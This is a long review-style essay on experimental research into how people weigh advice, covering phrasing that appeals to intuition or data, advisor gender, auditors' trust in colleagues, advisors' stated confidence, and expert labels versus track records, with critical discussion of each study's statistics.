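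The phrases may also have changed how sure the colleague sounded. "The analysis shows" sounds more confident than "intuitively I would say". Tzioti's ratings covered only how analytic each phrase seemed, so confidence could explain some of the apparent effect of form.

### When a hunch is good enough

Tzioti cites work describing intuition as learning shaped by experience, which suggests that a hunch deserves more weight when it comes from an experienced person. Experiment 2 tested whether students agree. Another 118 students did the potato chip task, and the colleague was either a junior product manager like themselves or a senior one.

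In Experiment 3, 102 students played a junior account manager choosing which of two unreleased films, *Case 39* or *Shutter Island*, an entertainment company should market. The students saw a poster and a plot synopsis for each, and then a junior or senior colleague argued for *Shutter Island*, using the same opening phrases as before.

| Experiment | Advisor | Gut phrases | No phrase | Data phrases |
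|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Potato chips | Colleague | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 2. Potato chips | Junior colleague | 0.00 | – | 0.30 |
| 2. Potato chips | Senior colleague | 0.25 | – | 0.33 |
| 3. Films | Junior colleague | 0.28 | – | 0.33 |
| 3. Films | Senior colleague | 0.50 | – | 0.31 |

*Mean weight of advice in Tzioti's three experiments. Experiments 2 and 3 had no group without an opening phrase.*

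Advice that appealed to data received a weight of between 0.30 and 0.33 (last column), whoever gave it and whatever it was about, while the weight of a hunch ranged from 0 to 0.50. Tzioti and colleagues conclude that people doubt intuitive advice by default and accept it only when something else suggests it is accurate. An appeal to analysis seems to need no such support, since the students gave about as much weight to a junior colleague who mentioned data as to a senior one who did.

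The mean weight given to a junior colleague's hunch was 0.00, but the standard deviation was 0.40, so some students must have moved towards the advice and others away from it. A small change could produce a large weight, such as −0.4 for a student who went from 90 to 86. Students could easily drift a few points by accident because the slider went back to the middle before the second answer.

Seniority may have mattered because the students thought a senior manager's intuition was better. Siding with a senior colleague may also have seemed safe, since they were playing a junior employee whose recommendation would go to top management. Gold, Kadous and Leiby (2024), in *Does Status Equal Substance*, found that real auditors sometimes rely on high-status specialists because they see them as influential rather than more competent.

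The result for films is the most surprising, because a senior colleague's hunch beat the same colleague's appeal to data. That difference is statistically significant on a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.04). The evidence that it depended on the colleague's seniority is weaker (p ≈ 0.07).

It is also unclear which feature of the films made the difference. The thesis attributes it to structure, the extent to which a task has accepted rules for reaching an answer. But 154 students rated the two tasks similarly on a scale from 0 (well structured) to 10 (ill structured), giving the potato chip decision 5.4 and the film decision 6.2. The 2014 article refers instead to experiential products, which people buy for the experience rather than to own.

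Other research makes the second explanation plausible. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, people who had bought material goods such as a camera by intuition, and chosen badly, felt worse about it than people who had compared the features first. *Deciding to be authentic* reports experiments in which the importance of being true to oneself in a decision affected how far people thought one should rely on intuition and how far they endorsed advice from experts or algorithms.

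Neither finding fits the film task exactly, because the students were choosing for a company, not for themselves. A simpler possibility is that a gut reaction to a film is some evidence of how audiences will react, since the person having it is a potential viewer, while a feeling about the Italian snack market provides no similar evidence.

None of the three experiments tested the quality claim. The colleague's arguments were equally good in every group, and he always recommended the same option. No group received advice in which the data supported a bad launch or a hunch favoured the worse film, so the results show how far people moved but not whether they distinguished good advice from bad.

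### The same phrases from a man and a woman

A later experiment, *Advisor gender and advice justification in advice taking*, used Tzioti's procedure with larger and more varied samples. Participants played a product manager who had to tell the board how strongly they recommended launching a new electric boiler. The investment was about $70 million, large for a company with annual revenue of $400 million, and the expected return was 9.2%, below the 10% minimum the company wanted. A fellow product manager called Peter or Anna then made three points in favour, about publicity, the company's image and customers' willingness to pay more for green products, introducing them with phrases about either intuition or data.

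The researchers ran the experiment with 347 US workers recruited online, who each received 50 cents, and with 137 Brazilian professionals from banks, oil companies and other firms. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of 317 US workers and 119 Brazilian professionals.

| Advisor | US workers, intuition | US workers, data | Brazilian professionals, intuition | Brazilian professionals, data |
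|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Anna | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

*Mean weight of advice in *Advisor gender and advice justification*.*

Data phrases raised the weight of advice by a statistically significant amount in both samples, so the effect of form is not limited to Dutch business students. The gap is about 0.24 standard deviations among the US workers and 0.40 among the Brazilians, much smaller than the 1.1 in Tzioti's first experiment, the potato chip task. The US workers still gave a colleague's hunch a weight of a third, which is about usual for advice in general.

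The researchers excluded eight Brazilians whose weight on the advice was below −0.1, meaning they had moved away from it. If hearing about a colleague's intuition puts some people off, it would show in these participants, so excluding them could make the effect of the form of justification look smaller than it was.

Among the US workers, only Peter benefited from mentioning data. The researchers suggest that people expect men to be analytic and so find the phrase more believable from a man. They found no significant difference between Peter and Anna among the Brazilians, which they take as a possible sign that gender stereotypes are fading, at least among managers. The results don't support this contrast between the two samples. Data phrases helped Peter more than Anna by 0.12 in the US sample and by 0.08 in the Brazilian one, and with only 119 people, the Brazilian estimate is far too imprecise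 to distinguish from either 0.12 or zero.

The slider in the boiler experiment may measure how easily participants could defend their decision as well as how strongly they believe the boiler will sell. Participants read that the decision was critical for their career and that they would give their recommendation at a board meeting. The researchers point out that a decision based on analysis is easier to justify if it goes wrong, while "I followed a colleague's hunch" sounds like poor management. A participant might therefore move the slider further after hearing about data because she has something to tell the board, even if she is no more confident that the boiler will sell.

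This mechanism differs from the one Yaniv proposed, in which reasons give the judge evidence. Here a justification could help because it lets the judge defend her decision to others, even if she doubts the evidence. The two mechanisms would be hard to separate in any experiment where participants have to answer to somebody else. Yaniv's own participants answered to nobody, so they had no need to defend their decisions.

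### Well and poorly justified advice among auditors

When auditors check a company's accounts, they often have to judge figures that nobody can know exactly, and they may later have to defend their conclusions to a reviewer or regulator. They also regularly ask colleagues for informal advice. Audit firms encourage this because they believe it makes auditors more sceptical and improves their judgment, according to ExpertFile's *The challenge of accurately weighting contrary advice* (2018).

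Kadous, Leiby and Peecher (2013), in *How do auditors weight informal contrary advice*, studied how much weight auditors gave to advice that contradicted their own view. They tested whether the weight depended on how justifiable the advice was and on whether the auditor had a stronger or weaker social bond with the colleague who gave it.

This comes closer to testing the quality claim than the marketing experiments do. In those experiments, "my gut tells me" and "the market research data tell me" were labels on the same three points. In auditing, however, justifiability is part of what makes advice good, because a conclusion that an auditor can't defend is a bad conclusion. Auditors should therefore give better justified advice more weight, whether or not they are close to the advisor.

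Kadous and colleagues found that auditors who did not specialise in the subject weighted a distant colleague's advice according to how justifiable it was, but gave a close colleague's advice a lot of weight whether or not it was well justified. The researchers call this a trust heuristic, meaning that the auditor treats the relationship as a guarantee and does not assess the advice objectively.

So the quality claim is false as a general rule, since the same kind of auditor could weigh a justification well in one situation but failed to in another, depending on whether they felt a need to examine it. Trust led these auditors to accept a weak justification, while in the experiments on reasoning problems, distrust seemed to make some people overlook a good argument.

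Specialists were less prone to trust a close colleague blindly, but they discounted a close colleague's advice when it was better justified, even though they rated it as relatively high in quality. Kadous and colleagues suspect that the cause is wounded pride. A specialist may dislike being shown by a peer, with good reasons, that she is wrong about her own subject. The experiment does not establish this explanation, which they leave for others to test.

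Whatever its cause, the specialists' behaviour shows that people can ignore the quality of reasons in two different ways. The non-specialists failed to assess a close colleague's advice properly, while the specialists recognised good advice but did not use it. An experimenter who only asked people to rate the advice would have missed the specialists' mistake, which is a reason to be careful with studies that judge explanations by users' ratings.

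ExpertFile adds that both mistakes made the auditors' conclusions harder to defend. The two mistakes call for different remedies, though. Non-specialists would need to examine a friend's advice more closely, while more careful reading would hardly help a specialist who already knows that the advice is good.

*Auditors' Use of Formal Advice from Internal Firm Subject Matter Experts* (2014), a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech, suggests one way to get people to examine advice more closely. Professional auditors read a case about a complex issue, made a first judgment, received advice from an expert within their firm and then made a final judgment. The advice came in two versions, and only the better one took account of all the relevant facts about the client. Some auditors knew from the start that an expert would be involved, and others found out only later.

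Auditors who knew that they would receive an expert's advice worked harder to understand the client's situation, and the quality of the advice then had less effect on their accuracy. Those who didn't know put in less effort, were less discerning and accepted more of what the expert told them. Their judgments could be less accurate when the advice was poor.

This dissertation varied the advice itself as well as its justification, so it cannot isolate the effect of the justification. It does suggest why professionals accept weak advice even when they know enough to spot it. In the poorer advice, the expert left out some of the client's facts, and only an auditor who had studied those facts could notice the omission.

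## Advisors who sound sure

"The market research data tell me" may have persuaded Tzioti's students partly because it sounds more certain than "my gut tells me". Advisors can also state their certainty outright, for example as a percentage, without giving reasons. A judge who cannot check the advice can use the advisor's certainty to decide how much to trust it, but this helps her only if advisors are right more often when they sound sure.

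Early evidence came from experiments by Sniezek and Van Swol (2001), in which advisors knew more about the subject than the judges they advised. The advisors stated their confidence and earned a reward when the judge answered correctly. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports that judges who trusted their advisor more were more willing to take the advice and felt more confident after using it.

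Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) tested whether five factors predicted when a judge would give the same answer as an expert advisor: the judge's trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, any prior relationship between them, and the judge's power to set the advisor's pay. Trust and confidence each correlated with matching the advice. But in a stepwise regression, which adds factors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction, only the advisor's confidence was significant.

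This doesn't show that sounding confident made the advisors more persuasive. They stated the confidence they felt, and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confident advisors in such experiments tended to be right. On an easy question, the advisor will be sure and the judge may already have the same answer, so some matches may reflect prior agreement. An advisor who knows the subject well may also give better reasons when the two talk.

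The regression also does not show that trust is unimportant. If judges trust advisors because they sound sure, trust will add little to a prediction that already includes confidence, even if trust is why judges take the advice.

Even if confidence did persuade these judges, they may have been right to trust it. The advisors gained when the judge was right, so the advisors had good reason to report their confidence honestly, and both sides knew this. To test whether people follow confidence when they shouldn't, researchers have to vary confidence separately from accuracy.

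### Two advisors with the same record

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students read the forecasts of two fictional financial advisors, who judged how likely each of a series of stocks was to rise. As Sah and colleagues describe the design, both advisors always predicted the same direction and were right about 18 of 24 stocks, but one expressed 15 percentage points more confidence. When the moderate advisor put the chance of a rise at 65%, the more confident one put it at 80%. The moderate advisor's confidence roughly matched how often he was right, so the more confident advisor was overconfident.

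In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Two thirds said they would rather hire him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence led them to overestimate how often he had been right relative to the other advisor. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and makes more correct judgments.

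The students may instead have judged the advisors stock by stock. Both advisors predicted the right direction for 18 of the 24 stocks, and each time the overconfident one's figure was closer to what happened. Anyone who counted which advisor came closer would therefore have favoured him by 18 to 6.

Counting this way ignores how far off his misses were. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising, and we score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. If the stock rises, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 65% scores 0.12, so the bolder forecast is better. If it falls, they score 0.64 and 0.42. On average the bolder forecast is slightly worse, at 0.25 against 0.23, but a student would have to compare the sizes of the errors over many stocks to notice.

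The students also had little at stake. They made no forecasts of their own and apparently earned no money for choosing the better advisor, as Sah and colleagues note. The two advisors would be equally useful to an investor who buys every stock that is more likely to rise than fall, but overconfidence would hurt an investor who put more money on the more confident forecasts.

### Being confidently wrong

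Other experiments had suggested that overconfidence backfires. Sah and colleagues describe work by Tenney and others in which people read invented eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to an unsure witness's. On this view, people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence about the particular advisor, and then they go by the evidence.

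To reconcile this with the stock experiments, Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands from 90 to 230 pounds, saw which band a fictional advisor chose, and revised their estimates. They believed the advisor had seen a full-body photograph. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100.

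Each participant had one of four advisors. Two were confident, claiming to be 95% sure on average, and two were unsure, averaging 30%. One advisor of each kind got the first five photographs right, and the other missed all five by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each of these. For the last five photographs, every advisor gave the correct band without stating any confidence, and participants no longer saw the true weights. Finally, participants rated their advisor on qualities including competence, reliability and trustworthiness.

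| Advisor | Study 1 | Study 2, with free information about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

*Mean credibility ratings in Sah and colleagues' experiments, where participants could see the advisor's errors.*

Confident advisors who were wrong got the lowest ratings (bottom row). This is reasonable, because an advisor who really had a 95% chance of being right each time would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts. An advisor with a 30% chance of being right would do so about one time in six.

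Participants gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. The advisor's confidence made no significant difference to their influence, even when the advisor was inaccurate. Advisors who had missed all five photographs still had a fair amount of influence, perhaps because participants thought the advisors had seen better pictures.

The researchers' formula for the weight may have hidden an extra penalty for confident errors. They divided the size of a participant's change by the gap between her initial estimate and the advice, ignoring direction. Someone who started at 150 pounds, received advice of 180 and moved down to 135 would have a weight of 0.5, whereas the usual formula gives −0.5. If confident errors drove some people away from the advice, those people would have been counted as persuaded.

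### When nobody checks

Study 2, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied how easily participants could find out about the advisor's errors. One group was told after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, a second was never told, and a third could buy this information before each photograph for one lottery ticket. An accurate estimate earned at most two tickets.

When the information was free, participants again gave more weight to accurate advisors than to inaccurate ones (0.82 against 0.53), and confident advisors had no significant advantage over unsure ones (0.72 against 0.63). Without the information, participants could not tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones (0.77 against 0.79), so they followed confidence, which was unrelated to accuracy, and gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60.

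Participants who couldn't check a confident, accurate advisor rated him 3.54, well below the 4.41 he got from those who could. Yet both groups followed him about equally, giving his advice weights of 0.89 and 0.84. Ratings of an advisor were a poor guide to his influence, as with the auditors who rated a colleague's advice highly and then discounted it.

In the third group, participants gave confident advisors a weight of 0.77 and unsure ones 0.54. They bought information only 22% of the time. Of those with a confident advisor, 35% checked him by buying information at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Yet they had more to lose from a confident advisor's errors, because they followed his advice more closely. Participants who never bought information gave confident advisors twice the weight of unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). Among those who did buy it, confidence made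 no difference, but buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways, since participants chose whether to buy.

Sah and colleagues conclude that confidence sways people when accuracy is hard to check. Their evidence is good but not decisive. Confidence raised the weight participants gave an advisor by 0.33 when they had no information about errors and by 0.09 when they had it for free. The reported statistics imply a p-value of roughly 0.07 for the difference between these effects.

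Their results also suggest why the students in the stock experiments kept preferring the overconfident advisor even though they saw how the stocks did. Real advisors are far more likely to overstate their chances by 15 points than to claim 95% and be wrong every time. The smaller overstatement is much harder to catch, so an advisor may gain influence from it without ever being penalized.

### When confidence deserves weight

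Under the formula for the best weight, a judge should respond to an advisor's confidence only as far as it predicts his errors, and ignore it if it doesn't.

Confidence is useful in this way only if it is higher when the advisor is right than when he is wrong, and calibration doesn't guarantee that. An advisor who is right 70% of the time and always says he is 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help the judge decide which of his answers to follow. Another advisor with the same accuracy might say 95% when he is right and 85% when he is wrong. He is badly overconfident, but a judge who had learned this pattern would know which answers to follow.

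Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people notice when an advisor's confidence tracks its accuracy. On each trial, the 46 participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard from one of four virtual advisors, who said either "I'm sure" or "I think". Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was always right when sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, so participants could not favour whichever advisor sounded sure most often.

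Informative confidence can matter more than accuracy. Participants were right about 71% of the time on their own. One advisor was right only 60% of the time, but his confidence was informative, and he was sure half the time. If participants followed him when he was sure and otherwise kept their own answer, they would be right about 85% of the time. Always copying the more accurate advisor, whose confidence was uninformative, would make them right 80% of the time.

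Participants rated accurate advisors as more competent than inaccurate ones, and advisors whose confidence was informative as more competent than those whose confidence was not. Half the participants never learned the correct answers. Their ratings showed similar tendencies, although neither was quite statistically significant in that half alone. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback judge an advisor by whether the advisor agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of their own answer.

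Agreement is informative, but it understates how good an advisor is. If the judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two options they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on only 62% of questions. If she takes that rate of agreement as his accuracy, she will underestimate him. If both rely on the same mistaken sources, they will agree when both are wrong, and she will overestimate him.

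Judges also make mistakes when they compare confidence between people, because people use the scale differently. Suppose a judge and her advisor are equally accurate, but her confidence averages 60% and his averages 80%. On a particular question, she is 70% sure and he is 80% sure. He sounds surer, but only her confidence is higher than usual, so she should lean slightly towards her own answer.

Haran and Weisel describe the relation between advisors' confidence and their accuracy as weak to nonexistent. Sah and colleagues say that the two often go together, though sometimes only weakly and sometimes not at all. Gruning and Krueger, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, think that confidence is a good sign of expertise in "kind" environments, where feedback is quick, accurate and easy to get. With such feedback, advisors can learn when to feel sure, and judges can catch advisors who exaggerate.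 A weather forecaster's errors are plain by the next day, whereas a management consultant's predictions may be too vague or too far in the future for anyone to check.

Many advisors also earn their money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is right. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe research suggesting that some advisors knowingly exaggerate their confidence because they expect to benefit, and that people are more likely to choose advisors who give more precise estimates. A computer program can express confidence in every answer without penalty. According to Haran and Weisel, people keep using the confidence heuristic even when advisors inflate their confidence to influence them.

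However, advisors sometimes seem more expert when they sound less sure. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, although *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* had reported signs that students who enjoy hard thinking liked the overconfident advisor more. An advisor who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying his confidence, even if this lowered his average confidence. It makes sense to look for variation, because confidence that never changes can't show which answers are better. But an advisor who varied his confidence at random would presumably seem just as expert.

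### How far judges correct for an advisor's habits

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how well people allow for these differences between advisors. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, estimated the direction in which some of the dots were moving together, and stated how likely their estimate was to be within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an artificial advisor's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction.

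Each of 89 people worked with seven advisors, for 54 trials per advisor. The researchers built the advisors from the participant's own results. One advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two others were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. Another two matched the participant's accuracy and average confidence, but one's confidence was a strong guide to whether it was right (a correlation of 0.7) and the other's was no guide. The seventh matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and how well its confidence predicted whether it was right.

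Zonca and colleagues also built a statistical model that calculated the best final answer on each trial from the information the participant had at that point. This let the researchers compare how much weight participants gave the advice with how much they should have given it.

In Experiment 1, with 46 people, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36, though the advisors were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants fell furthest short of the model with the best advisor, which was 20 points more accurate than they were. Their final accuracy was 12 points below the model's, and they would have scored 6 points higher by copying the advisor.

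| Advisor is 20 points above the participant in | Change in weight, participants | Change in weight, model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Average confidence | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Confidence on this question, relative to each one's average | +0.10 | +0.14 |

*Approximate effects, calculated from Zonca and colleagues' regression estimates for Experiment 1.*

Being 20 points more confident on average increased an advisor's influence as much as being 20 points more accurate (first two rows). Participants partly allowed for this confidence. If they had taken every stated percentage at face value, the extra 20 points would have raised the weight by about 0.10. They removed a little under half of that effect, compared with about four fifths for the model.

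Participants said they were 69% sure on average but were right only 46% of the time. The advisor that was as accurate as the participants but 20 points less confident was therefore close to calibrated, yet it influenced them less than one that was as overconfident as they were.

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake. When an advisor was surer than usual, participants moved too little towards its answer. This was mostly because they neglected changes in the advisor's confidence, since they made nearly full use of changes in their own. So people can give too much weight to an advisor who generally sounds confident, and too little to the differences in confidence that would show them which answers to follow.

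Participants were also poor at recognising whose confidence was worth following. They responded more to confidence when it was more informative, but their adjustment was only about a third as large as the model's. When they later estimated how confident each advisor had been when right and when wrong, their answers did not significantly distinguish the advisor with highly informative confidence from the one with uninformative confidence. They believed the first was about 7 points more accurate than they themselves were, although it was equally accurate. The participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment may likewise have sensed that some advisors were better without knowing why.

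Overall, people came no closer to the model's weights when they were shown each advisor's habits instead of having to work them out. In Experiment 2, another 43 people saw their own figures and the advisor's before each block of trials, including a graph of how confident each had been when right and when wrong. Their mean weight of advice was 0.35. They made slightly better use of the advisor's confidence on individual questions, but the advisor's average confidence still swayed them too much.

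These advisors were openly artificial and had no motive to exaggerate, and judging moving dots is unlike most real decisions. But participants learned the right answer after every trial, which should have made it easier than usual to correct for an advisor's habits.

The second experiment also helps to explain egocentric discounting. Participants had read how accurate they and their advisor were but still favoured their own answers, even when they knew the advisor was 20 points more accurate. This supports Soll and Mannes's finding that overrating oneself does not fully explain discounting. Overconfidence may still contribute, since the participants who most overestimated their chances of being right on individual trials discounted advice more.

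Participants whose own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy also tended to use advice less well, and they were usually less accurate to begin with. When Zonca and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how closely they followed the model, the top third gained 13 points of accuracy from advice on average. The bottom third gained at most 2 points from nearly every advisor and lost 4 with the least accurate one.

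## Advisors presented as experts

Zonca's participants saw how accurate the advisor had been after every trial. Most people who take advice have much less information. A patient rarely sees a surgeon's results, but she knows his title and which hospital employs him. Perceived expertise, meaning how competent the judge believes the advisor to be, can rest on a description such as a title or on a track record of actual results. A title may have little to do with those results. Whether perceived expertise makes people follow good advice more than bad advice therefore depends on how much they rely on descriptions, and on what they do when a description and a track record conflict.

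### What a description is worth

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 measurements from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. They also grouped the measurements by what judges had read about the advisor. The average weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice (such as from a novice), 0.37 when it was neutral (such as "another participant"), and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The last group included both people presented as experts and averages of many earlier participants' estimates.

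When Bailey and colleagues put several predictors into one model, only the description of the advisor predicted how much weight judges gave the advice. The judges' age and gender and the individualism of their country made no detectable difference.

Under the formula for the best weight, even the highest of these weights, 0.48, is right for an advisor whose error variance is about 8% larger than the judge's own. So judges treated advisors who were supposed to be better than them roughly as equals. A weight of 0.32 is right for an advisor with about twice the judge's error variance.

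The true effect of a good description may be smaller still. Bailey and colleagues checked for publication bias by testing whether small studies tended to report higher weights than large ones, as they would if small studies with low weights had stayed unpublished. Small studies did tend to report higher weights across all the data (p = 0.012). The researchers then used trim and fill, a method that estimates the results of studies that seem to be missing and adds them in. The adjusted weights were 0.29 for poor descriptions, 0.36 for neutral ones and 0.41 for good ones. With this adjustment, a good description adds 5 percentage points over a neutral one instead of 11.

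This correction is uncertain because Bailey and colleagues found no significant bias when they tested each of the three groups separately. Small studies may also report higher weights for reasons other than bias, such as using different tasks.

Bailey and colleagues argue that judges hardly distinguish an unknown advisor from a poor one, because they give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the chance of good advice. But their own model found a small, significant difference between the two (p = 0.037), and in the corrected figures the unknown advisor is slightly closer to the expert than to the novice.

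When the description was neutral, judges gave the advice a weight of 0.35 if the question had one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 0.55 if the answer was uncertain or a matter of opinion. That 20-point difference is larger than the 16-point difference between novices and experts.

### Perceived and actual accuracy

Bailey and colleagues also state that only advisors' perceived accuracy, not their actual accuracy, uniquely predicted how much weight people gave their advice. If that were right, experts' influence would have little to do with whether their advice was good.

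Their analysis doesn't support this claim. They could code the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the measurements, so they left it out of the model that compared the predictors. Accuracy predicted the weight of advice when they tested it on its own, but these results don't show whether it still matters once perceived quality is taken into account.

An advisor's accuracy can influence a judge only if she can notice it. She may know enough to recognise a good answer, or she may have seen how the advisor did on earlier questions. Sah and colleagues' participants favoured accurate advisors only when they learned about errors.

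Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, let judges learn from experience how good their advisor was. According to Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, the study paired people at random with a good or a poor advisor for a series of general-knowledge questions. Participants weren't told which kind they had, but they learned the correct answers as they went along. They gave the poor advisor a weight of 0.26 and the good one 0.52.

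This gap of 0.26 is wider than the 0.16 that Bailey and colleagues found between poor and good descriptions, though the tasks differed. They could not obtain the data for three of the four experiments, so their meta-analysis probably omits this result, which is some of the clearest evidence that actual accuracy matters.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisors' reputations formed quickly and that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. This asymmetry may be a sensible precaution against an advisor who has been lucky, but it also means a good advisor can lose influence after a few unlucky answers.

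Reputation may not explain the whole difference between 0.26 and 0.52, however. A good advisor's answers are closer to the truth, so they may have looked more plausible on each question. To isolate the effect of what judges believe about an advisor, researchers have to give everyone the same advice. Harvey and Fischer did this in an early experiment in which participants estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain from a coloured map. Pálfi and colleagues report that these participants relied more on identical advice when it came from advisors with more experience of the task.

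### An analyst and a taxi driver

*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) used identical advice to compare the influence of a label with that of a track record. In Experiment 1, 107 business students in Ankara looked at the prices of 12 shares over 30 weeks. For each share, they also saw an advisor's forecast for week 31 and the actual price. The forecasts were off by an average of 3% for one group and 15% for another. A control group saw the prices but no forecasts.

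The students then forecast the prices of 12 other shares, received the advisor's forecasts and could revise their own. At this stage every group received the same advice, which was off by 9% on average, and nobody learned the outcomes.

Students gave the advisor with the accurate record a weight of 0.42 and the one with the inaccurate record 0.18. They were right to give the accurate advisor more weight, but the difference should probably have been larger. If a student's own forecasts were off by 9% on average, and error variance rises with the square of the average error, the records would justify a weight of about 0.90 for the accurate advisor and about 0.27 for the inaccurate one.

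Önkal and colleagues also calculated the weight without regard to direction, as Sah and colleagues did. By this measure, the accurate and inaccurate advisors had almost the same weight (0.44 and 0.42). Some students must have moved away from the inaccurate advisor's forecasts, although a few extreme ratios could account for much of the discrepancy between the two measures.

In Experiment 2, another 93 students were shown no track record for the advisor. One group read that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst who knew a lot about forecasting share prices, another that it came from a taxi driver, and a third read nothing about its source. Taxi drivers in Turkey often talk about the economy and financial markets, so this source was less implausible than it might be elsewhere. Students gave the analyst's advice a weight of 0.47, the taxi driver's 0.24 and the unnamed source's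 0.40. They also rated the analyst's performance at 4.7 out of 7 and the taxi driver's at 3.2, although the forecasts were the same and the students had not seen any outcomes.

Önkal and colleagues conclude that records and labels affect an advisor's influence in opposite ways. Compared with the control groups, an accurate record raised influence but an inaccurate one did not lower it, while the taxi driver label seemed to lower influence but the analyst label did not raise it. This conclusion depends on how much weight each control group gave the forecasts. Both groups received the same forecasts from a source they knew nothing about, but the group in Experiment 1, which tested records, gave them a weight of 0.18, and the group in the label experiment gave them 0.40. If the Experiment 1 group had also given them 0.40, the accurate record would have raised influence by almost nothing and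 the inaccurate one would have lowered it a lot.

It is unclear why the control groups differed. The students in Experiment 1 had just studied 12 shares and their outcomes without any advice, which may have made them more confident in their own forecasts. It is safer to compare the other groups within each experiment. Reliance was 0.24 higher with the accurate record than with the inaccurate one, and 0.23 higher with the analyst label than with the taxi driver label. A one-line label on its own therefore changed the students' reliance about as much as seeing 12 forecasts with their outcomes.

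In Experiments 3 and 4, participants saw a record of accurate or inaccurate advice and then read that the advisor was an analyst or a taxi driver. Experiment 3 had 65 students, and Experiment 4 had 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice.

| Advisor | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst with an accurate record | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst with an inaccurate record | 0.15 | 0.36 |
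| Taxi driver with an accurate record | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver with an inaccurate record | 0.16 | 0.25 |

*Mean weight of advice in Önkal and colleagues' Experiments 3 and 4, counting only final forecasts between the first forecast and the advice.*

On average, an accurate record added 0.23 to the weight students gave the advice and 0.09 to the weight professionals gave it. The advisor's status as an analyst added 0.07 among students and 0.11 among professionals, but only the increase among professionals was significant. Önkal and colleagues infer that students generally ignored the advisor's status once they knew his record, while professionals used both.

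The difference between 0.07 and 0.11 is too small to show that professionals cared more about status. Students even gave the accurate analyst 0.15 more weight than the accurate taxi driver, and an experiment with 16 to 18 people in each of those groups could easily miss a real effect of that size. The two samples differed much more in how they responded to the advisor's past accuracy. Professionals gave an analyst whose forecasts had been off by 15% about as much weight as a taxi driver whose forecasts had been off by 3%.

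Önkal and colleagues suggest that professionals may be sensitive to an advisor's status because they are conscious of their own. Professionals may also doubt that anyone can predict share prices, so 12 good forecasts would look like luck to them. That would explain why they gave little weight to the record, but not why they would trust an analyst. The professionals' figures are also less complete. Both groups' figures leave out forecasts in which people moved away from the advice or went beyond it, which were more than a quarter of the professionals' forecasts and about a tenth of the students'.

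### High status and weak reasons

The advisors in the share-price experiments gave no reasons, so judges could assess them only by their label and their record. When an advisor gives reasons, a judge who is impressed by the label might not examine those reasons properly. Gold and colleagues tested this with 170 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands, who had an average of 8.2 years of experience.

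The auditors reviewed a client's valuation of its shopping centres. The client had converted future income into a present value using a discount rate of 4.7%, lower than the rates industry leaders used. A lower rate makes the properties look more valuable, and changing it by 0.1 percentage points altered their value by about 2.2%. A valuation specialist from the auditors' firm then gave his opinion.

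Every auditor read that the specialist had a normal work history and about as much experience at the firm as they did. Half also read that he sat on the board of a national charity, went to events attended by politicians and businesspeople, was very self-confident and usually spoke first in meetings. In an earlier survey, 53 other auditors rated a seat on a charity board much higher as a sign of respect (5.6 out of 7) than as a sign of knowledge (3.1). They rated a professional certificate 5.9 as a sign of knowledge.

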